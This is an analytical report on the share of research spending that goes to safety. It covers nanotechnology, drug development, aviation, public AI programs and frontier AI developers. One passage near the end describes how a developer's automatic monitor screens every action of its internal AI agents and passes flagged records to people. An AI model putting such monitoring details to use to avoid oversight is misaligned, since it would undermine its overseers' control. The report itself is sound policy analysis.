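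GAO examined 119 projects at the five agencies that accounted for 96 percent of the reported EHS money in 2006. Its staff read abstracts and grant applications, and discussed doubtful cases with the agencies. GAO found that 22 projects, worth $6.5 million of the $37 million, or about a fifth, did not belong in the category. NSF had funded 20 of the 22. They included pollution projects, such as better water filters, and large research centers that studied many subjects. NSF had counted part of the centers' budgets as EHS spending.

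The agencies do not seem to have meant to mislead anyone. Many of the 22 projects had begun under the old grand challenge for improving the environment. When that category disappeared, program managers chose EHS as the closest match.

The official total also left out useful safety research. From 2004 to 2007 the FDA ran 15 projects on the health risks of nanomaterials, including whether titanium dioxide particles in sunscreen pass through the skin. These projects did not count because the FDA had no research budget and paid for them from operating funds. NIH studies of drug-carrying particles did not count either, although they showed how toxic the particles were and whether they built up in the body. It is similarly hard to decide which AI research counts as safety research.

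In February 2008 the initiative published a strategy for risk research that listed 246 projects and put 2006 spending at $68 million, a much higher figure. That April, Maynard (2008) sorted the same projects into four levels of relevance in testimony to the House science committee, *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008*. "Highly relevant" projects focused explicitly on the health, environmental or safety implications of nanotechnology. "Substantially relevant" projects had another main aim, but researchers could learn a good deal about risk from them. The two lowest levels covered work such as research on new medical treatments that also produced some data on hazards, and the development of new kinds of microscope.

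Only 62 of the 246 projects were highly relevant to health and environmental safety, and they cost an estimated $12.8 million. Maynard then searched his own larger inventory, which included work the initiative had missed, and found $20.4 million of highly relevant research.

The six counts below all refer to fiscal 2006. The shares are approximate because all of them use GAO's rounded total of $1.3 billion.

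| Who counted | What they counted | Amount | Share of $1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The initiative, 2008 strategy | Projects relevant to EHS | $68 million | 5.2 percent |
| Maynard, larger inventory | Highly or substantially relevant | $37.8 million | 2.9 percent |
| The initiative, budget report | Mainly about EHS risks | $37.7 million | 2.9 percent |
| GAO | Mainly about EHS risks, after checking | $30.5 million | 2.3 percent |
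| Maynard, larger inventory | Highly relevant | $20.4 million | 1.6 percent |
| Maynard, the initiative's own list | Highly relevant | $12.8 million | 1.0 percent |

Maynard's broader total almost exactly matches the government's budget figure. This is partly luck, since the two totals include different projects. But it suggests that much of the dispute was about whether to count research whose main purpose was not safety, rather than about how much research existed.

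The $68 million is the least reliable of the six figures. The initiative did not report how much each project received, so nobody could check the sum. Its list also included the National High Magnetic Field Laboratory, which Maynard rated only marginally relevant. By his estimate, the laboratory received $28.6 million a year, more than twice the total for all 62 highly relevant projects. The listed projects' full funding adds up to well over $68 million, so the initiative probably counted only part of some budgets.

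Maynard's $12.8 million has problems too. He gave no amounts for NIST projects, although GAO accepted two of them, worth $2.4 million, as risk research. But the projects he classed as highly relevant included nearly $950,000 for a program on "border asthma" and about $655,000 for two studies of regulation and oversight, which are closer to ELSI research.

Maynard also used the smaller figure to compare the United States with Europe. He told Congress that European countries had spent about $24 million on highly relevant research in 2006, nearly twice the American amount. Most of that gap disappears if his own figure of $20.4 million is used for American spending.

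GAO's $30.5 million is probably the best estimate of spending on hazard research, because GAO staff checked individual projects with the agencies that funded them. Adding the $1.6 million that other agencies reported, which GAO did not check, raises the share to about 2.5 percent. Maynard's narrower count is better for judging how much research addressed the most urgent safety questions.

GAO recommended clearer guidance on what to report as EHS research, and the White House science office generally agreed with its findings. But when GAO looked at the 2010 figures, it still could not tell whether some of the projects it reviewed were mainly about risk. These made up 18 percent of the projects, about the same proportion as in 2006. Agencies still had no detailed guidance, so it is uncertain how much of the reported growth to $90 million was real.

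### Why the 10 percent minimum failed

Maynard first asked for a sum of money rather than a percentage. In 2006 he proposed spending at least $100 million over two years on targeted risk research, according to the Wilson Center's *Nanotechnology Development Suffers from Lack of Risk Research Plan, Inadequate Funding*. That came to $50 million a year, more than four times what he estimated the government was spending on highly relevant work. He based the amount on an assessment of the most urgent research needs, whereas James Watson made no such assessment before choosing a percentage for the genome project.

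In his 2008 testimony, Maynard kept the figure of $50 million a year but argued that at least 10 percent of federal nanotechnology research money should go to EHS research, with the amount above $50 million paying for more exploratory studies. He did not explain why he chose 10 percent. That share would have been about $153 million in 2009, twice what the President had requested for EHS research.

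The House science committee's draft bill included the 10 percent minimum, according to Maynard, and the committee asked witnesses whether a minimum was "reasonable and necessary". The minimum seems to have been dropped within weeks. *Nanotechnology Bill Moves to Floor* (2008), the American Institute of Physics' summary of the bill the committee approved that spring, describes cost projections, a public database of risk projects and a senior official to oversee the work, but no minimum.

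The House passed the bill by 407 votes to 6 on June 5. Gordon, by then the committee's chairman, still complained that the government had no "adequately funded" program of risk research (House Committee on Science and Technology's *House Passes Legislation to Strengthen Nanotechnology Safety Research* (2008)). In July, senators introduced their own version, under which an advisory panel would recommend how much to spend (Bergeson's *Bill to Reauthorize NNI Introduced in Senate* (2008)). That version would not have fixed a share in law.

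Neither version became law. The last major action on the House bill was in September 2008, according to ProPublica's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008*. Supporters tried again in 2009 with H.R. 554, one of three nanotechnology bills discussed in the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2009). The 2009 version still called for a public database, but it did not become law either. So the 10 percent minimum would not have become law even if the committee had kept it.

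AIP's summary doesn't explain why the minimum disappeared, but the structure of the initiative would have made one hard to apply. A nanotechnology minimum would have applied to the combined spending of 13 agencies, while the genome project's 5 percent applied to one institute's budget. GAO noted that some environmental and industry groups wanted central control over the priorities and funding of nanotechnology research, which it thought would not fit the way the government pays for research.

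The agencies best placed to study risks also had little of the money. In the 2009 request, the defense and energy departments had nearly half of the initiative's budget but only $4.8 million for EHS research. NIOSH and EPA had the expertise but only $21 million between them for all nanotechnology research. To meet a 10 percent minimum, either the large departments would have had to start studying toxicity, or someone would have needed the power to move their money elsewhere. Maynard recognized this and asked for a coordinator with authority over funding.

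A minimum would also have encouraged agencies to count generously. Ten percent of the 2006 budget was about $130 million, and the initiative had already listed $68 million. Without strict definitions, agencies could have closed much of the remaining gap by relabelling work on water filters and medical research as safety research.

### What the research found and who used it

By 2008 researchers knew that some nanomaterials can enter cells, and that nanoparticles can move along nerve cells and cause proteins to misfold, which might lead to disease. They had also learned that weight is a poor guide to toxicity, because surface atoms are the ones that react with living tissue, and a gram of very small particles has far more surface area than a gram of larger ones.

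These findings showed that nanomaterials could be hazardous, but regulators also needed to know how much people were exposed to and what dose was harmful. GAO compared the 97 genuine risk projects of 2006 with the priorities the government's working group set the following year. Nineteen of the 43 projects on human health studied how nanomaterials interact with cells and tissues. Only three of the 25 environmental projects addressed the top priority in that area, measuring effects on individual species and checking whether existing tests could detect them. No project aimed to produce certified reference materials, the standard samples that laboratories use to compare their results.

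The mismatch is understandable, since the agencies had started these projects before the working group ranked anything. It also reflects who funded the research, since 56 percent of the reported EHS money came from NSF, which funds basic science and has no regulatory role. The Consumer Product Safety Commission and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, did no research of their own and relied on other agencies for data.

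The research had its clearest practical use in workplace safety. In 2006 NIOSH was spending about $300,000 a year on a study of how carbon nanotubes damage the lungs, and slightly more on whether surface area is a better measure of dose than weight. In 2011 it recommended limiting ultrafine titanium dioxide, a category that includes nanoparticles, to 0.3 milligrams per cubic metre of air, one eighth of its limit for larger particles of the same substance. In 2013 it recommended a limit of 1 microgram per cubic metre for carbon nanotubes and nanofibers, because animal studies, including its own, had found inflammation and scarring in the lungs.

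These limits are only advice. Binding limits for most workplaces have to come from OSHA, which has not set one for carbon nanotubes. But EPA has used its powers over new chemicals to require protective equipment for workers who handle particular nanotubes. Other results were reassuring. For example, studies of sunscreen found that very little titanium dioxide gets through healthy skin.

NIOSH did this work on a small budget, spending $4.3 million on its 23 EHS projects in 2006. Maynard wrote "The unthinkable has happened!" in *2020 Science Archive* when NIOSH was about to receive another $5 million in 2009.

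## Do medicines and aviation spend more on safety than on performance?

Whether drug companies spend more on safety than on performance depends mostly on which clinical trials count as safety spending. The trials most clearly concerned with safety account for about 4 percent of the average cost of developing a new drug for the US market, while all human trials account for about 92 percent. Aircraft makers also pay for a lot of testing, but they rarely publish the cost, and much of it is part of ordinary engineering.

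### The evidence behind the claim

CFG claims that spending on safety often exceeds spending on performance in medicines and nuclear power. It gives no figures for this in the online summary of its report, but in the full report it attributes about 90 percent of pharmaceutical research and development spending to safety, counting quality assurance and all clinical trials. For nuclear power it says only that the industry is "often thought" to spend a similar proportion, which can't be confirmed from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budgets. CFG also says that aviation, aerospace and car companies invest more in performance and spend "up to half" of their budgets on safety, so by its own account the claim doesn't extend to aircraft.

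CFG's source for the 90 percent is a blog post by a physician who has worked in clinical trials, *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*. The post gives a range of 50 to 90 percent, and CFG uses the top of it. The post also breaks down the cost of a hypothetical billion-dollar drug:

- $335 million for clinical trials
- $225 million for work before the trials
- $330 million for other candidates that failed
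- $100 million for developing the manufacturing process and making the drug

The first three items total $890 million. An analyst can therefore reach 90 percent only by counting nearly everything except manufacturing as safety, including the search for a molecule that works and the drugs that companies dropped for not helping patients. The physician concedes that the costs are hard to separate.

CFG then claims that drug companies spend 45 times more than AI companies on safety. It gets this number by dividing 90 percent by 2 percent, but the 2 percent is an estimate of how much published AI research is about safety. Dividing a share of company spending by a share of publications doesn't compare spending in the two industries. The calculation also uses a very broad definition of safety for medicines and a narrow one for AI.

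### What each stage of drug development costs

To develop a drug, researchers first search for a compound that acts on a disease, then test it in cells and animals. In phase 1 trials, they give the drug to a few dozen people, mainly to find out which doses are safe. In phase 2, they usually give it to a few hundred patients and look for signs that it works and for side effects. In phase 3, they typically compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in more patients. In phase 4, they follow patients after the drug goes on sale.

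The most detailed official estimate of the costs is *Drug Development*, a model that Sertkaya and Berger (2024) produced for ASPE, the planning office of the US health department. A peer-reviewed version by Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, has the same totals. The model multiplies the number of trials by the patients in each trial and the cost per patient, which is based partly on real trial contracts. For phase 3, an average of 2.66 trials with 630 patients each, at $53,180 per patient, comes to $89 million.

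The table gives average costs in millions of 2018 dollars. The last row combines the FDA's review with studies after approval.

| Stage | Cost for one approved drug | Share | Cost including failed drugs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before human trials | 11.8 | 7 percent | 139.1 | 27 percent |
| Phase 1 | 7.1 | 4 percent | 57.1 | 11 percent |
| Phase 2 | 21.0 | 12 percent | 100.9 | 20 percent |
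| Phase 3 | 89.3 | 52 percent | 154.3 | 30 percent |
| Review and phase 4 | 43.5 | 25 percent | 64.5 | 13 percent |
| Total | 172.7 | | 515.8 | |

Only 8.5 percent of the candidates that enter the first stage reach the market, so the cost of each approved drug includes the early costs of about twelve candidates. The increase in the last row looks too large. The FDA's fee is $2.6 million and 88 percent of the drugs it reviews win approval, so failed applications should add less than a million dollars. Correcting this would change the other shares by only about one percentage point.

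Sertkaya and colleagues also give a figure of $879 million that includes the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited. Work before human trials makes up 40 percent of that figure, because the money spent on it is tied up longest. Forgone returns don't belong in a safety share, because they aren't money spent on any tests.

None of these estimates isolates animal toxicology, the part of the first stage most clearly about safety. Sertkaya and Berger's definition of the stage also covers finding a biological target for the drug and improving a promising compound. The stage's cost is one of the weaker numbers in the model. Drug companies have long said they can't easily assign early research to particular compounds, so the model assumes that this stage costs 44.6 percent as much as the first three phases of trials, after allowing for failures. That ratio comes from an older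 study that used data volunteered by anonymous companies and doesn't fully explain how it was calculated.

Spending reported by companies shows a similar pattern, though with a smaller share for trials. PhRMA (2022), a trade association of large drug companies, reports that its members spent $102 billion on research and development in 2021. The first three phases of trials took 49 percent, phase 4 took 13 percent, and work before human trials took 15 percent. Another 18 percent was unclassified. Even if all of that went to trials, trials would make up only 80 percent of the total. *R&D Costs of New Medicines* (Simoens and Huys, 2021) reviews earlier estimates. In the few studies that break down the cost of a new medicine, clinical development accounts for 50 to 58 percent.

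### Why trial costs are hard to divide

Suppose a company tests a drug for high blood pressure on 1,000 patients. At each visit, a nurse measures the patient's blood pressure to see whether the drug works and takes a blood sample to check for liver damage. The blood pressure reading is also safety data, because a patient whose pressure drops too far may faint. Dropping the liver tests would save only some laboratory fees, and dropping the blood pressure readings would save just as little, because the company would still have to recruit the patients, pay the clinics and check the records. Most of the trial's spending serves both purposes, so any split between safety and performance is a convention.

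Real trial budgets make the problem worse because they have no separate safety component. ASPE divides them into costs for patients, for sites and for the study as a whole. Patient costs, such as recruitment and medical procedures, make up between 10 and 70 percent of the total, depending on the disease and the phase. The rest covers expenses such as ethics approval, site monitoring and project management.

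Whether a drug counts as safe also depends on how well it works. Terminally ill patients may accept severe side effects from a drug that could save them, but healthy people would not accept the same effects from a vaccine against a mild virus. Regulators therefore need evidence of a drug's benefit to decide whether its risk is acceptable, which is a fair argument for counting some efficacy testing as safety spending.

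There is a stronger argument for counting less of the cost of trials as safety spending. The number of patients affects a trial's cost more than any other factor, and statisticians commonly choose that number so that the trial can detect a benefit. The resulting trials are often too small to find rare harms. By a standard rule of thumb, if no patient in a group has a particular side effect, researchers can be 95 percent confident that its true rate is below three divided by the size of the group. An average drug's phase 3 trials enroll about 1,700 patients in all. If half of them take the drug, a side effect that never appears could still affect up to about one patient in 280. A company interested only in safety would want a larger group taking the drug.

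Since 1938, US companies have had to show that new drugs are safe. In 1962, Congress also began requiring proof that they work. The later requirement is a major reason companies run large controlled trials, so it would be misleading to count the whole cost of those trials as safety spending.

### A low and a high safety share for medicines

The narrowest reasonable numerator is the cost of phase 1 alone. Phase 1 includes some dosing work that isn't strictly about safety, but it leaves out animal toxicology and all the safety data from later trials, so the resulting share is almost certainly too low. The broadest numerator in the table below is the cost of all human trials. Adding the first stage would raise the share above 95 percent, but it would count the search for new drugs as safety work. The middle row adds half the cost of phases 2 to 4 to phase 1. This split is arbitrary, but it shows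 how much the share depends on those phases.

| Safety spending | Share of cost for one approved drug ($172.7 million) | Share of cost including failed drugs ($515.8 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 only | 4 percent | 11 percent |
| Phase 1 and half of phases 2 to 4 | 48 percent | 40 percent |
| All human trials | 92 percent | 68 percent |

CFG's 90 percent is close to the highest figure in the table, but that figure leaves out the cost of failed drugs. Companies can't avoid that cost, so the last column, which includes it, is the better guide to what the industry spends.

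Safety would take up more than half of the total only if at least 52 percent of the cost of phases 2 to 4 counted as safety, or 68 percent with failed drugs included. Counting some animal testing would lower both thresholds. Even so, 68 percent is hard to justify because companies run the largest trials mainly to prove that a drug works. CFG's claim holds for medicines under a broad definition of safety spending, but not if trial costs are split evenly between safety and efficacy.

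These are shares of development cost, and the same spending is a much smaller share of sales. In 2021, PhRMA's members spent $9.2 billion on phase 1 trials, about 2 percent of their $483 billion in sales, and $63.6 billion on all trials, about 13 percent.

### Aviation

Public research budgets could be used to estimate a safety share for aviation, but CFG doesn't use them. NASA's Airspace Operations and Safety program also studies how to move more aircraft through crowded skies with fewer delays, so counting all of it would overstate safety research. A count limited to that program would also miss safety work in others, such as studies of ice in jet engines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for research on cabin fires, icing and aging aircraft, all of which are clearly hazards. It also studies noise and emissions, which affect people's health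 but have little to do with crashes.

A share taken from program titles would therefore have the same weakness as the early nanotechnology figures. Even an accurate safety share for the FAA would be little help in judging whether aviation as a whole spends more on safety than on performance. Manufacturers pay for most of the work of developing an airliner, so the FAA's share, like the nuclear regulator's, would leave out most of the spending on performance.

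Manufacturers must show regulators that a new aircraft design meets safety rules before airlines can fly passengers in it. For example, they may bend a wing until it carries one and a half times the heaviest load they expect in service. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard for aviation software, DO-178C, which requires documentation and traceability throughout the software's life. Engineers link each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it, and the FAA and its European counterpart can audit the records.

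This is compliance spending, but it is hard to separate from the cost of design. Engineers write software differently from the start when they know an auditor will trace every requirement. A second hydraulic system makes an aircraft safer, but the company pays for it as part of the aircraft. The wing test also helps performance, because engineers who know exactly what load breaks a wing can avoid making it heavier than necessary.

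Estimates of the total depend on how much of this work they include. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* puts the cost of developing a new airliner at $10 billion or more, and the cost of testing and certification at hundreds of millions, less than a tenth of that. The same post suggests that testing and quality assurance together cost about as much as manufacturing, a comparison that leaves out spending on performance. The physician who wrote the post describes this estimate as the result of a "brief investigation" that needs more work.

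CFG reports that checking critical avionics software, the programs that help control an aircraft, costs seven times as much as developing it. Checking would therefore make up seven eighths of the combined cost. But this software is only one part of an aircraft, and the checks also show whether it does its job, such as holding a course accurately. The figure therefore combines safety with performance, as drug trials do.

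Companies also spend heavily on testing products that aren't dangerous. CFG quotes an estimate that debugging, testing and verification make up 50 to 75 percent of development costs at typical commercial software companies. Most of these companies' products can't kill anyone, and they test them because customers won't pay for software that doesn't work. A high testing share is therefore weak evidence that an industry puts safety first.

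These figures can't show whether aviation spends more on safety than on performance. Answering that would require a manufacturer's accounts for a whole aircraft program, with a stated rule for dividing the cost of work that serves both purposes.

### Paying for safety without a research set-aside

Medicines and aviation show that a law can produce a great deal of safety spending without requiring a fixed percentage. PhRMA's figures cover only research that companies paid for themselves. These companies spent $9.2 billion on phase 1 trials in 2021 with no set-aside requiring it. They did so because they couldn't sell a new drug without evidence from human trials, and each company could weigh the cost of the trials against the sales it expected.

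An industry can therefore have a small budget for hazard research and still spend heavily on safety. Suppose a government spends $10 million a year on new methods of testing for liver damage, and companies spend $5 billion on trials that use them. The research is 0.2 percent of the combined spending, but that does not mean the industry neglects safety. The genome project's 5 percent for ELSI research had a different purpose, because no regulator required such research before a company could sell a product.

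Company spending can't replace all public research, however. A drug company has good reason to find out whether its own drug damages the liver, but less reason to develop a better liver test that its competitors could use for free. It also has an interest in favorable results, so regulators need enough expertise to judge the evidence. A rule that requires proof of safety works only if someone already knows what to test for and how, which hazard research often has to find out first.

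## What share does AI give to safety, counted the same way?

Canada's 2024 AI package gave about 2 percent of its money to a safety institute. In the United States, funding explicitly labelled for AI safety around the same time was less than 1 percent of civilian federal funding for AI research. The shares in Sweden and Britain are roughly 10 and 13 percent, though the Swedish money pays for ethics and social research, and the British denominator is weak. Among frontier developers, Anthropic has reported that safety work took about 6 percent of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026. No developer has published an audited safety share.

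### Public programs

The public figures are announced budgets, which can differ from what a program ends up spending.

Sweden's arrangement is the most like the Human Genome Project's. The Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program (WASP) funds technical research, and a sister program, WASP-HS, funds humanities and social science research on how AI affects people and institutions. Both depend mainly on foundations created by the Wallenberg family of industrialists, so they are public mostly in that the work happens at public universities.

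WASP-HS has up to 660 million kronor for 2019 to 2028, and WASP has about 6.2 billion for 2015 to 2031, including contributions from universities and companies. The money for WASP-HS doesn't come out of WASP's budget, so the denominator has to include both programs. WASP-HS's share is then 660 million out of 6.86 billion kronor, or 9.6 percent. But the programs run for different lengths of time, and WASP-HS averages 66 million a year to WASP's 365 million or so, which makes its share about 15 percent in the years when both run.

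This is ELSI research, so the figure can be compared with the genome project's 5 percent but not with a share for hazard research. WASP engineers who study how to keep a robot or a model reliable do hazard research, but WASP's overall budget doesn't list their work separately.

Canada's share is easier to reconstruct because the government announced all the parts together. The April 2024 budget included about 2.4 billion Canadian dollars for AI, most of it over five years:

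- $2 billion for computing capacity
- $200 million for AI start-ups and for businesses adopting AI
- $100 million to help smaller companies develop and use AI
- $50 million to train workers whose jobs AI may disrupt
- $50 million for a new AI Safety Institute
- $5.1 million to enforce a planned AI law

The institute's share is 2.1 percent. Adding the enforcement money, which is compliance spending, raises it to 2.3 percent. The worker training responds to one of AI's social effects, but it isn't research.

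Computing capacity makes up more than four fifths of the package. Without it, the institute's share would be 12 percent instead of 2.1 percent. Leaving it out is hard to justify, because computers are one of the main costs of AI research. But some of the researchers who use them will study safety, so 2.1 percent probably understates the package's support for safety. The package covered only new money and left out Canada's existing AI strategy.

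The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and funds research on safeguards. Its annual budget in 2025 was about £66 million. Britain has no obvious total to compare this with, because public money for AI is spread across research councils, government departments, supercomputers and defence. One possible total is the roughly £2 billion that the government's 2025 spending review promised for its AI action plan. Over four years, that is £500 million a year, and the institute's budget is 13 percent of it.

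That share is almost certainly too high for British public AI spending as a whole. If the research councils, defence and other departments spent another £500 million a year on AI, the share would fall to under 7 percent. The institute also runs established tests on new models, and the OECD's rule would not count that work as research.

The US total is more certain, but the safety spending is harder to identify. Congress allowed up to $10 million in fiscal 2024 for an AI safety institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In late 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $10.9 million in grants for research on safe learning systems, through a program that a private foundation partly funded. Together, these two items equal about 0.7 percent of the roughly $3 billion a year that civilian agencies were spending on AI research at the time.

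The figure is rough. It overstates the yearly share because the NSF grants cover several years, but it also leaves out a good deal of research on reliable and trustworthy AI that federal agencies fund under general programs. The government's budget reports sort AI research mainly by agency and have no category like nanotechnology's "responsible development", so a more accurate count would require reading the project descriptions one by one, as auditors did for nanotechnology in 2006.

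| Program | Numerator | Denominator | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 2015–2031 | WASP-HS: 660 million kronor | WASP and WASP-HS: 6.86 billion kronor | 9.6 percent |
| Canada, 2024 budget | AI Safety Institute: C$50 million | AI package: C$2.4 billion | 2.1 percent |
| Britain, about 2025 | AI Security Institute: £66 million a year | AI action plan: about £500 million a year | about 13 percent |
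| United States, about 2024 | NIST institute and NSF safety grants: $21 million | Civilian AI research: about $3 billion | about 0.7 percent |

The differences between countries come partly from the choice of total. The Canadian and British figures both compare a safety institute's funding with a government plan, but computing capacity dominates the Canadian plan. The American figure uses nearly all civilian AI research as its total, which is much wider than a single government plan. Britain's share would fall if it were calculated the American way, though probably not as low as the American 0.7 percent, because the British institute's yearly budget is several times larger.

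### Anthropic's 6 percent

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the company's AI research AI systems now do, how well it oversees those systems, and how it divides its compute. Anthropic calls the numbers a snapshot and expects them to change if developers agree to slow down together.

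Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 6 percent of the compute used for AI research and development went to safety work in one sample week, July 13 to July 20. For research and development driven by AI systems, the share that week was about 12 percent. The two percentages can't be added because the second has a smaller denominator. The second may be higher because large training runs use a lot of compute without an AI agent directing the work.

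Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists three examples of what Anthropic counted as safety: alignment (getting a system to act as its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), and evaluation (testing). Alignment and interpretability are mostly hazard research. Evaluation includes inventing new tests and running old ones on new models, so the 6 percent probably contains some routine testing.

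Anthropic's supervision of its own AI agents raises the same question on a larger scale. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform, and an automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reviewed records afterwards, flagged roughly 100,000 a week for further automated checks, and passed about 50 to people. All of this uses compute and makes accidents less likely. Under the OECD's rule, designing the monitor is research, but running it is closer to compliance spending. The result could change a good deal depending on whether the 6 percent includes the monitors.

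Anthropic considers its estimates conservative. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the company's warning that compute is an imperfect measure of safety investment, because some safety research depends more on human expertise. Counting only compute can therefore understate safety's share. Suppose a developer spends $6 billion on research compute, with 6 percent going to safety, and $1 billion on researchers' pay, with 20 percent going to people working on safety. Safety would receive 6 percent of compute but 8 percent of the combined spending. Anthropic's three measurements don't include staff or money, so the size of this effect at Anthropic is unknown.

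The figures cover only a single week, which is a bigger weakness. If a large training run ended on July 12, research compute would drop and the safety share would rise without anyone doing more safety research. A run starting that week would have the opposite effect. Regular publication would solve this, and Anthropic plans to keep reporting the numbers. Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that the labels are also weak, because the company sorted its own work on a "best-effort" basis.

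### What the share-offering documents show

A company that wants to sell stock to the American public must first file a registration statement, known as an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic filed a draft confidentially in June 2026 and a public version on October 26. The S-1 includes the company's financial statements, so it is the most likely place to find a safety share that outsiders could rely on.

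Neither version seems to include a figure for safety spending. Reuters saw the draft before publication, and The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic did not disclose how much it had spent on safety research. In the draft, Anthropic did tell investors that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers, and that the returns on it are unclear.

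The public version of the filing divides costs into standard accounting categories. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* describes three main ones: serving paying customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Safety research would mostly fall under research and development, along with the training of new models. All three categories include compute, which the company plans "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", according to the filing as quoted by Gan. Gan took the split between customers and everything else from the filing, but had to take the safety share from Anthropic's September post.

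That division is still useful, because it shows what the 6 percent is a share of. Paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and 27 percent in the first half of 2026, by Gan's calculation. The rest went to research, model development, internal use and people who use Claude, the company's AI model, for free. Tom's Hardware also estimates the cost of the free users:

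| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free users, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

If safety took 6 percent of the $5.93 billion, it received roughly $356 million of compute in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's operating costs for those six months were about $17 billion, the sum of its revenue and the $693 million operating loss given in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

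| Denominator | Amount, first half of 2026 | Safety compute as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for training, research and internal use | $5.93 billion | 6 percent |
| All compute | $8.95 billion | 4 percent |
| All operating costs | about $17 billion | 2 percent |

These figures depend on several assumptions. The sample week came just after the six months ended and may not have been typical. Internal use probably includes work that Anthropic would not call AI research, so the dollar amount could be lower. The last row understates the share because it includes everyone's pay in the total but leaves out safety researchers' pay from the safety amount. Even this rough conversion shows that a figure of 6 percent for research compute could be only 2 to 4 percent of a wider total. The genome institute's 5 percent also shrinks when measured against its whole budget.

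According to Gan, Anthropic also told investors in the filing that it has delayed releases and limited early access to some models so that its safety measures could keep up. A delay can cost a company far more in lost sales than a research team does. But lost sales, like drug companies' forgone investment returns, don't belong in the numerator of a research share.

### Other frontier developers

Anthropic's figure appears to be the only measured safety share that a frontier developer has published. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of the compute it had secured was a promise about future use, not a measurement. OpenAI has filed for a share offering, but Tom's Hardware notes that the filing is confidential. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, a much larger company, so even detailed Alphabet accounts might not show what the laboratory spends.

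Outsiders know more about how much compute AI companies devote to research than about how much of it goes to safety. Gan cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, that OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. For Anthropic, the 2025 estimate is about 60 percent. These estimates include some safety work but don't separate it. If OpenAI had spent 3 percent of all its compute on safety in both years, safety's share of research compute would have risen from 4 to 6 percent, because research made up a smaller part of the total in 2025.

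Publications offer a cross-check. The Centre for Future Generations, for example, estimates that safety makes up 2 percent of published AI research. Counting a single company's papers can mislead, because its safety share falls when it publishes more about its products, even if its spending has not changed. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* finds a steady fall in the safety share of Anthropic's publications, but notes that the teams working on capabilities may simply have become more vocal.

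### Work that serves both safety and sales

The hardest AI research to classify is research on making models do what people want. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers and mark the ones they prefer, and developers adjust the model to give preferred answers more often. Researchers first developed the method for safety, but it also made chatbots much more helpful, so companies would pay for it even if they had no interest in safety.

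Suppose a rater compares two answers to a question about household chemicals. One is clear and includes a warning about fumes, and the other is confusing and has no warning. The rater prefers the first, and the model becomes a little safer and a little more useful. The company paid for a single judgment, so the cost can't be divided between safety and usefulness, and the same problem arises with the cost of drug trials.

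The effect of this choice can be measured with Delaney and Guest's data. They found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Enhancing human feedback was the largest category, with 31 papers. Interpretability had 19, robustness (how well a system copes with unusual inputs) had 10 and safety evaluations had 9. The other categories had three or fewer each.

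A broad count therefore gives 80 papers, and a narrow count that excludes the human feedback work gives 49, which is 39 percent fewer. Neither count is a safety share, because Delaney and Guest did not count the companies' other papers.

The narrow count probably removes too much. The human feedback category also includes "debate", in which two AI systems criticize each other's arguments while a person judges which is right. Debate is meant to help people supervise systems whose work they can't check unaided. Delaney and Guest consider it too early in its development to help with current products, so a company that pays for it is unlikely to be seeking immediate sales. The same is true of a proposal to train each new system to imitate a person assisted by many copies of an older one.

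Even in the broad count, Delaney and Guest left out research on fixing problems in systems already in use, preventing model theft and making society more resistant to AI-enabled attacks. Some of the categories kept in the narrow count also have commercial uses. For example, a model that handles strange inputs well is both safer and easier to sell. Delaney and Guest accept that there is "no clear boundary" between safety research and commercial research. They also suggest that companies keep some safety results to themselves because a competitor could use them to build a better product.

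Whether to count safety work that also has a commercial use could affect Anthropic's figure as much as the choice of total. If half of the compute that the company labelled as safety also improved its products, a broad count would still give 6 percent, but a count limited to work with no commercial use would give 3 percent. Anthropic hasn't published a breakdown showing the real proportion.

A reasonable compromise is to report both a broad figure, which would include everything with a serious safety purpose, and a narrow one, which would include only work that a company has little reason to fund for its own profit. The narrow figure is more useful to governments and charities deciding what to fund. Delaney and Guest tried to identify such work, and named three areas where they found few or no papers and expected little change in companies' incentives: deliberately built examples of misbehaving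 systems, risks from AI systems interacting with each other, and new designs meant to be safe from the start. Together, these areas accounted for 3 of the 80 papers.

### Checking a company's labels

Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). The total amount of compute is relatively easy to verify because chips are physical objects that use a lot of electricity, but it is much harder to verify what the compute is used for. As Gan explains, the company that runs a data centre can tell whether its chips are training a model or answering questions, but it is harder to tell safety research from capabilities research.

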